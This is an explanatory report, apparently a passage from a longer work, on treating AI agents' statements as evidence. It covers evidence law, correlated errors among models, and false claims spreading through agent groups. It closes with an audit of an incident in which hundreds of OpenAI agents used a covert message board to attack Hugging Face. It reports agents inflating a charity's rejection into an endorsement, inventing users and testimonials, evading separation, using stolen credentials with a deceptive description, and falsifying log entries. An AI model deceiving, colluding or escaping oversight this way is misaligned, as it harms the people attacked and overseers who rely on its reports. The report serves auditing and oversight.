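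| Testimony from someone else | 801 to 807 | The statement falls under an exception to the ban on hearsay |
| Absence | 803(7), 803(10) | Somebody regularly kept records of such matters, or a diligent search found no public record |

*§ 23.03 OPINION RULE*, a chapter of a handbook on evidence, illustrates the line between observation and inference. As a witness leaves a room, he sees A advance on B with a clenched fist. When he returns, B is wiping blood from his face and A has skinned knuckles. "A struck B" is a deduction, because the witness has no personal knowledge of the blow. He can describe the fist, the blood and the knuckles, and the jury can draw the conclusion. According to *§ 23.04 Key Points*, the opinion rule favors such direct impressions and excludes conclusions mainly to bring out the more concrete testimony behind them. An investigator can treat an agent's claim that "the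 deployment worked" the same way, by first asking what the tool returned.

Under Rule 805, each layer of a report within a report needs its own exception to the hearsay rule. If a witness says the agency told her that the landlord said the boiler works, she is passing on two statements, the agency's and the landlord's, and either could be wrong.

Rule 401, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the lowest standard. Evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. In this report's terms, its likelihood ratio must differ from 1, a test that Sonnet's search of its own blog would fail.

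The rules also contain a limited version of "a report stands until there is reason to doubt it". Under Rule 803(6), a business record can be evidence if the business routinely kept such records and someone with knowledge made this one, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event. The party that offers the record must first show that it meets these conditions. The record then stands unless the opponent shows that the source or the method is untrustworthy.

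Machine records can be admitted with a certificate instead of a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic process that "produces an accurate result", and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device if a qualified person certifies a digital identification of the copy, usually by matching hashes. A harness's log of tool calls could plausibly qualify under Rule 902(13). An agent's closing message would be hard to certify as the product of an accurate process, because more than a third of the coding reports that Yang, He and colleagues sampled contained an unfaithful claim.

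*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026) discusses the criticism that a related rule on machine processes confuses whether a record is authentic with whether it is reliable.

### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to close

An agent can't take an oath, so its statements reach a court through a person or a document. The hearsay rules restrict what a witness can repeat from another person, but they define a statement as something a "person" asserts. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He proposes to treat such statements as hearsay, which would let courts exclude most of them and admit those that fit an exception.

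The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI output because the rule's remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This could equally be an argument for Bellin's proposal, since the hearsay rule mostly excludes statements whose makers the other side can't question in court. The committee instead compared AI output with expert opinion and proposed a new Rule 707. The rule would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would then have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods.

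The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026), trial lawyers objected that it could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that the cost of technical experts would favour rich parties.

In May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being and revised it. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence. It requires advance notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests as such proof, which would in effect let a measured error rate replace an explanation.

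Another draft rule, 901(c), deals with deepfakes and would shift the burden of proof much as the tenant's and landlord's agents did. At present, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence that a jury could find it genuine. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026) explains that under the draft, if an opponent first presented signs of fabrication, the party offering the recording would have to prove that it is more likely genuine than not. A bare accusation would not shift the burden, a protection that GPT-5 lacked.

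Neither draft is law. The committee heard experts on both on 15 October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the speakers struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had reported a deepfake challenge. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, judges have to apply the existing rules to whatever an agent wrote.

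## When several agents repeat the same claim

How much agreement among agents proves depends on where each agent got the claim, though agreement alone can look like proof, as it did when all the others endorsed the accusation against GPT-5. If three agents each looked for themselves, their reports are three separate observations, but an agent that only repeats another's report adds no evidence.

### Three witnesses or one

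Suppose three agents tell the tenant that the letting agency has written. An agent that searches the mailbox would report this 80% of the time if the agency has written and 20% of the time if it hasn't, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If all three agents searched and their mistakes are unrelated, the ratios multiply, and even odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

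But if only the first agent searched and the other two repeated its message, they would have repeated it whether it was true or false. Their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, however many more agents repeat the message. A tenant who needs a probability of 90% before acting could act in the first case but not in this one.

The messages alone may not show whether agents who agree have independent evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, describes three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One has read its audited accounts, another has seen payment data from its banks and a third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments, but all rely on one credit-rating report. Bara proves that a method using only the analysts' statements can't in general tell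 the two groups apart, because copies can differ in wording and independent findings can be identical.

Bara also had a model write reports on invented documents, then combined the reports as if each had its own source. With one report, the calculated range contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, the range was far too narrow and contained the true value only 26.3% of the time. Grouping similar reports did not fix this. Changing how the reports presented their content altered the estimated number of sources by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the real number of sources altered it by only 0.04. An investigator therefore has to trace each report through the run records to the tool output it came from.

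### Agents that make the same mistakes

Agents that check a claim separately can still be wrong together, for example because they use the same search service or had similar training. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better and measured how often they erred on the same questions. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly this many independent judges:

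n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges, made by giving five small open models two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.206 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three models were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges, even though they come from different companies.

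The same discount can be applied to the tenant's three agents. *Split the Labor* (2026) adds the logarithms of the sources' likelihood ratios and discounts sources that depend on each other. If the three agents count as 1.4 independent ones, the odds are 4 to the power of 1.4, or about 7 to 1, a probability of 88%. This figure is a rough guide because the discount is exact only for a particular kind of normally distributed error, as Bara shows.

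A panel with correlated errors can still be very accurate. On 400 of the comparisons, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but was right 91.5% of the time, because many of its members were weaker. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses agreement among independently trained models to choose between answers, and likewise treats uncorrelated errors as decisive for the method's success. Agreement between different models is therefore evidence, but usually weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

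### One false witness among five

Repetition does the most harm when the original report is false. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Each agent played one character and knew only what that character had seen while present. No agent could work out the object's final location alone, but two or three honest agents could by combining what they had seen.

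In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Only Hannah and Lucas see the last move. Mason saw Hannah put the turnip in the bottle, so he honestly reports that he last saw it there.

The researchers ran every story twice with each of three models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.5. All five agents were honest in one run, and in the other, the agent in a role like Hannah's lied about what it knew. The agents exchanged testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted privately. The results leave out the agent in that role in both runs, so a majority means at least three of the other four.

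| Outcome after the last round | All honest | One false witness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the correct location | 72.50% | 14.17% |
| Majority for the false witness's location | 4.44% | 43.33% |
| Majority for another location | 0.56% | 0.28% |
| No majority, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.50% | 42.22% |

Yan and colleagues used three kinds of false testimony, each in 40 stories. In the "Event" stories, the witness invents another move, as when Hannah claims that the turnip went back into the bottle after Lucas had moved it. In the "Coverage" stories, the witness claims to have watched for longer than it did, which makes an old location look like the latest one. In the "Source" stories, it passes on a true but outdated report and claims to have received it after the last move. An investigator would have to check the observation itself in the "Event" stories, the period the witness covered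 in the "Coverage" stories, and the date of the report in the "Source" stories.

With GPT-5.5, invented moves were the most harmful. False claims about coverage mostly left groups undecided, and groups recovered best from reports with a false date.

The fall from 72.50% to 14.17% overstates how badly the agents did. The researchers told them that at most one participant might be unreliable, and built each story so that two explanations fitted the testimony. Either Hannah was unreliable and the turnip was in the pantry, or Lucas was unreliable and it was in the bottle. "Unknown" was therefore a reasonable answer for everyone except Lucas, who knew he was honest. The clearer failure is that 43.33% of the groups settled on the false location.

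The true testimony did reach the discussion, and the other agents cited the two witnesses about equally often. But the rate at which they adopted the false testimony rose to 70.7%, compared with 25.4% for the true testimony. By the third round, among agents whose statements went back to only one of the two witnesses, the false account had passed through an average of 2.66 steps and the true one through 1.33. An agent that counted how many others made a claim would have heard the lie from several honest agents, although they all got it from the same witness.

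To test whether the liar had to keep arguing to mislead the others, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 and removed the agent in Hannah's role before the discussion. The remaining four agents reached the correct majority in 93 of 120 stories when the removed agent had said nothing relevant, but in only 37 when it had given false testimony once. In the last round, 273 statements by honest agents still cited the false testimony, and 197 adopted it. After removing an unreliable agent, someone therefore still has to find and correct the claims that other agents took from it.

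Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the events. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a correct majority in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants. But they reached a majority for the false location in only 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. When the observers joined the discussion, false majorities in the whole group fell by 90%. Correct majorities also fell, and more groups remained undecided.

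Yan and colleagues conclude that observers make a group more cautious without helping it find the truth. This caution seems mostly right, since two accounts fitted the testimony. It is especially useful when acting on a false claim would do more harm than waiting.

These stories were simple and constructed. The models did little or no reasoning before they answered, so they might do better with more reasoning. The liar also followed a fixed script, unlike an agent that makes an honest mistake.

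Even a unanimous vote may overstate agreement. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is?" In all four models, some agents that adopted a unanimous majority's answer after first giving a different one still internally represented the country behind their original answer. This doesn't establish what the agents believed, but it is a reason to record each agent's answer before it sees the others'.

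### Conflicts that get lost in summaries

A group of agents can repeat a false claim until it looks well supported, and it can also lose evidence that something is wrong. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this second problem in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, using teams in which a lead agent divides the work among other agents, called workers, and combines their reports. They took 11 document reviews from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, and planted 73 conflicts by changing a number in some documents but not in others, so that two documents might, for example, give different revenues for the same company and year. The final report was supposed to flag these conflicts.

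GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every review twice under each of three arrangements. In the first, one agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could use workers but could also read the documents itself. In the third, the lead could not read the documents and had to use workers, each with its own share. Across the three models and two runs, each arrangement gave 438 chances to find a conflict.

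| Share of planted conflicts | One agent | Workers optional | Workers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents had read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures had reached the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Teams that had to use workers found the least, even though they read the most. They read both figures in 301 cases, but both reached the lead in only 107. A worker that reads only one revenue figure sees nothing wrong with it and may leave it out of its summary. When the two figures had gone to different workers, the workers left at least one out of their reports in 73.2% of cases. Even when one worker had read both, at least one was missing from the reports in 50.5% of cases.

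The lead then missed many of the conflicts that reached it. In about 72 of the 107 cases, a single worker supplied both figures, and the lead flagged 72.2% of these conflicts. In the other 35 or so, the figures came from different workers, and the lead flagged 17.1%. A worker that reports both figures has probably noticed the conflict and may point it out, but when the figures come from different workers, the lead has to compare them itself.

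The second group may also have contained harder conflicts, since the researchers didn't decide which worker read what. But single agents flagged similar shares of the same conflicts, 33.3% in the first group and 28.6% in the second, so difficulty explains little of the gap. The counts are small, and all the conflicts were numerical.

If such a lead reports no conflict, that is weak evidence that none exists, and it gives little assurance to somebody about to buy a company. If we take 13.2% as the chance that the team flags a conflict that exists, then the team not flagging one lowers the probability of a conflict from 50% to 46%. With optional workers, the probability falls to 43%.

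### How a rejection became an endorsement

In the AI Village, one claim grew as agents passed it on. The agents' goal was to reduce global poverty, and Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Several Claude models then emailed charities about it. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, only Heifer International answered, sending separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

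Opus correctly understood the reply it received, but Sonnet inferred from the one it received that Heifer had read and reviewed the tool. Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this was "social proof". The others repeated the phrase, and the endorsement was increasingly exaggerated over dozens of emails. Sonnet wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that Heifer had tested its loading speed, although another agent, o3, had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus eventually wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally, although Opus's memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim.

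Someone who received emails from several of these agents might have thought that several sources confirmed the endorsement. But the claim in every email came from the same two rejections, which are evidence against it. Asking a single question, such as what Heifer had written, would have led the agents back to those replies.

Relaying doesn't fully explain the agents' false claims. Sonnet's message gave them a shared story about Heifer, but they evidently could exaggerate without one. When they later promoted a puzzle game, they made up users and testimonials for it without a false message from a colleague to prompt them.

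*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, describes agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI in July 2026. The agents shared a belief, based on a paper about the test, that the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. They had not observed such a check, and METR understands that OpenAI never implemented one.

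### Which remedies work

The obvious remedy is to keep the original source attached to a claim. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested this with claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Small open models passed each claim through five steps. At every step, the model had to write a "verified" summary for the next step, although it had no way to verify anything.

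When the models passed claims on as plain text, 62.67% of the claims kept their meaning after five steps with one model, and 31.33% with five different models. When each claim came with a record of its support, source, evidence and earlier relays, the shares rose to 96.95% and 95.73%. The test doesn't show which part of the record helped. The models also had to copy the record themselves, and in the five-model chain Mistral did so without error in only 64.60% of cases, so having the harness copy it would be safer.

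A record of this kind preserves a claim without checking it. *Faithful, Not Corrective*, a 2026 study of message formats, reports that a wrong name survived three more relays in 83 to 100% of chains, about as often as the right name did. A source label can also be false. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a claim, even if nothing authenticates the source. A link to a receipt or a stored tool output is harder to fake than a label the model writes.

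Marking relayed claims should prevent an agent from counting one source several times, which He and Yu call false corroboration. Under their rule, two claims count as independent only if each traces back to an accepted original source and they share no original source. A forecasting agent described in *AlphaBet* (2026) keeps a notebook for the same purpose, where it can record that three articles all cite one press release. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) proposes a graph that links related claims, identifies restatements and separates unverified claims from confirmed ones.

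It is less clear that telling a model to count each source once will help. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this on problems where the correct probability could be calculated. Two sources each gave three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. If one source's reports were exact copies, three that agreed were worth only one report as evidence. If their errors were independent, they were worth three, and at two levels of dependence in between, they were worth 1.7 and 1.3.

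Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. When the errors were in fact independent, this made them discard good evidence, and their probabilities went from nearly correct to typically off by about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse when the errors were independent, but it did better when the reports were copies. GPT-6 Luna came slightly closer to the correct probabilities even when the errors were independent, although its answers matched the rule in only 165 of 744 problems. Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on both the model and the reports, so it is best to test it first on questions with known answers.

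There is less evidence for keeping conflicts visible. A worker that finds different revenue figures in two documents could report both instead of choosing one, and a lead could pass the disagreement on to the user. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) argue for preserving disagreement in content moderation, where it may reflect different values, but a dispute about a revenue figure usually has a right answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing whether workers that preserve both figures help the lead find more conflicts, but they haven't run that test yet.

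The arrangement that let the lead read the sources found the most conflicts, 24.2%. It also let the lead decide whether to use workers, and the two GPT models used them in fewer than half of their runs, so the improvement may not come from source access alone. Still, it makes sense to let a lead open the documents behind any claim that matters.

Access to the sources doesn't help much if the agents draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared the same evidence and decided by majority vote accepted a rumour more than half the time. The rate stayed above half when a judge with access to the original material decided instead. The judge could read every source and still accept a connection that none of them established.

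## Auditing a large incident after the fact

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart during its hacking test. About 1,200 agents used this message board over several days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Three outside researchers then tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They had far more records than anyone could read, nearly all from the company whose agents had caused the incident.

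### Six days at OpenAI

The researchers spent two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July and returned twice in August at OpenAI's invitation, for six days in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. It also covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

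The researchers worked mainly with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 run records. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The researchers sorted the entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. Each run record contained one agent's actions and written-out reasoning. Many records were millions of tokens long, where tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads.

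The board showed what an agent had told the others, and the run record usually showed what it was trying to achieve. Different software wrote each, so the researchers could check one against the other, much as Dai and colleagues compared a harness's record with a second writer's. But OpenAI supplied both records, so the comparison couldn't reveal anything missing from both. At least 96 of the run records, about 7%, contained some falsified entries, though METR found only small and obvious ones.

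### Who chose the records

OpenAI picked the first 285 or so run records by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find out how an attack worked, but a poor way to measure how common anything was. Suppose such a search returns 270 agents that took part in the attack and 15 that didn't. Someone who read only those records would think that 95% of the agents had attacked, when the true share among users of the board was about 58%. The search would also miss any agent that attacked in a way nobody had thought of.

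It also matters that OpenAI, the company under examination, selected the records. Nobody could tell from a hand-picked set whether it had left out embarrassing ones, though nothing in the report suggests that it did.

On their second visit, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the 285 records contained the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the true share was roughly 30%.

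The larger sample was worth the trouble because it made the estimate much more precise. Three out of 15 fits any true share between about 4% and 48% (at 95% confidence), while 25% of 300 narrows the range to about 20% to 30%. The increase from three to six also shows that an untraced message doesn't prove a record is missing, because the search may have failed.

The researchers had already asked for broader data on 3 August, but offered to continue with what they had if their report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option because collecting more would take time. After the test showed that most of the attack's messages came from agents outside the set, OpenAI gathered more records and invited the researchers back.

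This time OpenAI searched the run records from 7 to 13 July of two models taking the hacking test for any mention of the message board's location. The search returned 1,196 records, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still ran the search, but an outsider can understand the rule and work out what it would miss, such as agents that communicated only elsewhere. The search also picked up agents that used the board without attacking anyone.

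Until they had the new records, the researchers thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, meant a phase in one of the agents' projects. The records showed that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given other agents hundreds of assignments.

### Tracing 100 messages

The researchers then repeated the coverage test on the full set of run records. They drew another 100 random messages from the board, leaving out shared files, and had an AI agent search every run record for the action that wrote each one. METR lists these results:

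| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its record ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a system reset had erased that part of its record | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that had probably written a script that sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

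The rows add up to 101. The four middle rows total seven messages, but the figure in the text is six, so one row is presumably off by one, which makes no practical difference.

How much can a sample of 100 support? If a share m of all messages came from agents missing from the set, the chance that 100 random messages would include none of theirs is

(1 − m)¹⁰⁰

For m = 3%, this is just under 5%. A test with no misses would therefore put the miss rate under about 3% at 95% confidence. The actual test had one miss, which raises the limit to about 4.7%. METR concludes that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. The best estimate is 99%, but the sample alone supports only a little over 95%.

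The set contains less of what those agents did, because some records end early or have gaps. METR estimates that it has a bit over 90% of the activity. Seven of the 100 sampled actions were not found, which supports a figure of at least 87%.

A larger sample would have supported a stronger claim. Showing that the miss rate is under 1% takes about 300 messages without a miss, and showing that it is under 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even 1% of the board's roughly 63,000 messages is 630, so a test of this size can't rule out that a few important agents are missing.

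Sampling messages also overrepresents the agents that wrote the most. An agent that wrote a thousand messages is a thousand times as likely to turn up as an agent that wrote one, and an agent that only read the board can't turn up at all. The sample also misses data that agents exchanged through other channels. Both OpenAI and the researchers found such exchanges, though the researchers think they were a small minority of the communication.

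### Putting times on the events

To work out who had influenced whom, the researchers needed to know when things happened. The run records gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the time of every action with the time and computing power available.

The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the time from its environment, for example by asking the computer for the date. They estimated the times of the steps in between by assuming that each step took equally long. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, step 120 is estimated to have happened at 10:10. The estimate is wrong if one of those steps took twenty minutes and the others a few seconds.

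To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to come in clusters, so a hidden one usually had another close by.

The researchers also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times they had read directly from the records were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes. By the formula used for the messages, ten good estimates show only that fewer than about 26% of such estimates are badly wrong, so most of the assurance comes from the larger test.

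With times of this quality, an auditor can tell that the board turned to Hugging Face on 11 July, but not which of two agents had an idea first if their messages are a minute apart. The auditor also can't reliably order events near the beginning or end of a run.

### The AI analysts

Nobody could have read all this in six days, so the researchers gave most of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers checked what they could by hand. But the excerpts and the agents' reports were hard to understand without a lot of context, so the researchers often had to rely on the agents' analysis.

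The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data in an early chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of records. An analyst given the open-ended task of looking for interesting events made many claims that didn't hold up, although it also found some real conflicts between agents.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they read about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three researchers, called the AI analysis "very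 credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents. An analyst running on the same model might reason the way the attackers did or deliberately protect them. The researchers noticed no lies but doubt they would have caught every one. A second analyst from another company would help only partly, because Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

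These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. If an analyst says that a certain action wrote a certain message, a person can check the record. A claim that something never happened is much harder to check. The researchers had the analysts search all the records for agents that tried to warn a human, and the analysts found between three and six that briefly considered it and none that tried.

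Suppose that if an agent sent a warning, there is a 95% chance that its record is in the set and an 80% chance that the analysts would notice it there. The search would then find the warning with a probability of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If the probability that a warning was sent was 50% before the search, finding nothing lowers it to 19%. Better coverage would barely change this result, because most of the remaining doubt comes from the chance that the analysts missed the warning.

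### Verdicts on condensed records

The analysts often ran teams of other agents, so the agent at the top worked from reports instead of complete records. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested whether a model's verdicts stay correct when it sees a condensed record. They used seven models as judges and about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks. Each judge saw the same run in full and in three condensed versions, and the researchers counted how many verdicts that were correct on the full record were no longer correct on the condensed ones.

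When several steps appeared as one, judges lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts. They lost 30.9% when they saw only the result of work that the agent had delegated, and 20.3% when a marker replaced the earlier part of the record. A lost verdict was either wrong or missing, and which of the two depended on how the judge worked, as these results for merged steps show:

| How the judge worked | Correct verdicts lost | Became wrong | No verdict |
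|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 16.4% | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| First had to identify the evidence | 34.5% | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Identified the evidence, then reviewed its verdict | 49.3% | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The direct judges gave the most wrong answers, even though they look the most robust. The others more often declined to decide, which is preferable if a wrong verdict could lead to an unfair accusation. The comparison is rough because each kind of judge started from a different set of correct verdicts. Judges that could ask for missing parts of the record still lost 25.0% of their correct verdicts, so being able to ask was not enough to prevent these losses.

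Giving judges back the missing detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking again without new evidence recovered 23 to 33%, a bare list of the tools used, in order, recovered 34 to 54%, and the exact record recovered 74 to 83%. The verdicts recovered without new evidence were evidently already unstable, so missing evidence doesn't explain the whole loss.

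Most of the judges were small or older models, and stronger ones may do better. Even so, anyone who condenses a record for an AI analyst should keep the original and consult it before acting on a verdict.

### What log analysis is for

A score that counted only solved tasks in the hacking test would not have revealed the attack, even if the score had been accurate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such scores can mislead in three ways. An agent may pass by taking a shortcut or fail because the test is broken; a good score may not carry over to real work; and a correct result may hide a dangerous action the agent took along the way.

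The researchers demonstrate this on τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents as customer service staff for an airline. AI judges searched the logs for tasks that seemed wrongly graded, and the researchers checked each one by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Some had ambiguous instructions, for example, and others had a reference answer that broke the airline's rules.

Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was to be expected because the researchers had started with tasks that almost every agent failed. They also found in the logs that customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the rules about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had about the same score.

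One objection to using AI judges is that somebody must then evaluate them, which raises the original problem again. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a finished log is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. METR's experience partly supports this. Its analysts seem to have been useful for narrow jobs, such as tracing a message, and much less reliable when deciding what was important or whether an agent had been deceptive.

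Kirgis and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what an analysis should establish, because this determines how much evidence it needs. To show that agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers only need to confirm a few cases by hand, and the search should mainly avoid missing any. To count the attackers, they need to know how often the search misses attackers and how often it flags innocent agents.

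The figure of about 700 attackers came from an AI classifier. If it caught 95% of attackers and wrongly flagged 20% of the other agents, 700 flags among 1,200 agents would mean about 613 attackers. An error of this size would change the exact number but not the broad picture. Kirgis and colleagues therefore suggest having people label a separate sample of logs, so that readers know the classifier's error rates.

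### What rests on OpenAI's word

The researchers couldn't run the main model, which made up about 95% of the agents in the incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody could put the agents in the same situation again, or change one detail to see whether they would still attack.

The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They relied on OpenAI's statement that the run records were unredacted, and largely on its estimate that the copied part of the board held at least 95% of the messages agents had exchanged through that system. By the time OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, agents had gained enough control over the system that they could probably have deleted messages. METR thinks they are unlikely to have done so but can't rule it out.

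OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers' private version had over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR first estimated that system resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity on the board, then lowered this to 3 to 4%, but readers can't follow the change because OpenAI removed the reasons for it.

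The Indian Express objects that OpenAI "dictated the terms", limited the investigation to a single week and gave the researchers only a few days of access. The official period was longer than a week, but the criticism is fair for the records the researchers actually saw. The investigation covered neither the agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May nor their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

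The investigation also left out the causes. Shortly before, METR had called for investigations into what drives such misbehaviour and how it arises from training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By that standard, this investigation did not answer the central question, and METR lists the role of training among the topics it did not cover.

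The researchers answer some of these objections in their report. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, and that OpenAI was forthcoming and provided more data when asked. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their claims. It seems reasonable to trust the facts they report more than the tone, and not to read much into what they leave out.

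OpenAI published its own account on the same day, covering the whole two months in less depth. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts it at 37 pages, against 91 for the outside report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike too. The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's account for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. Without the outside report, the public would have had little chance to judge that reasoning.

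OpenAI didn't have to give outsiders access, and another company might not. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that he believed the incident was unprecedented but couldn't know, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. He wants reporting to be mandatory.
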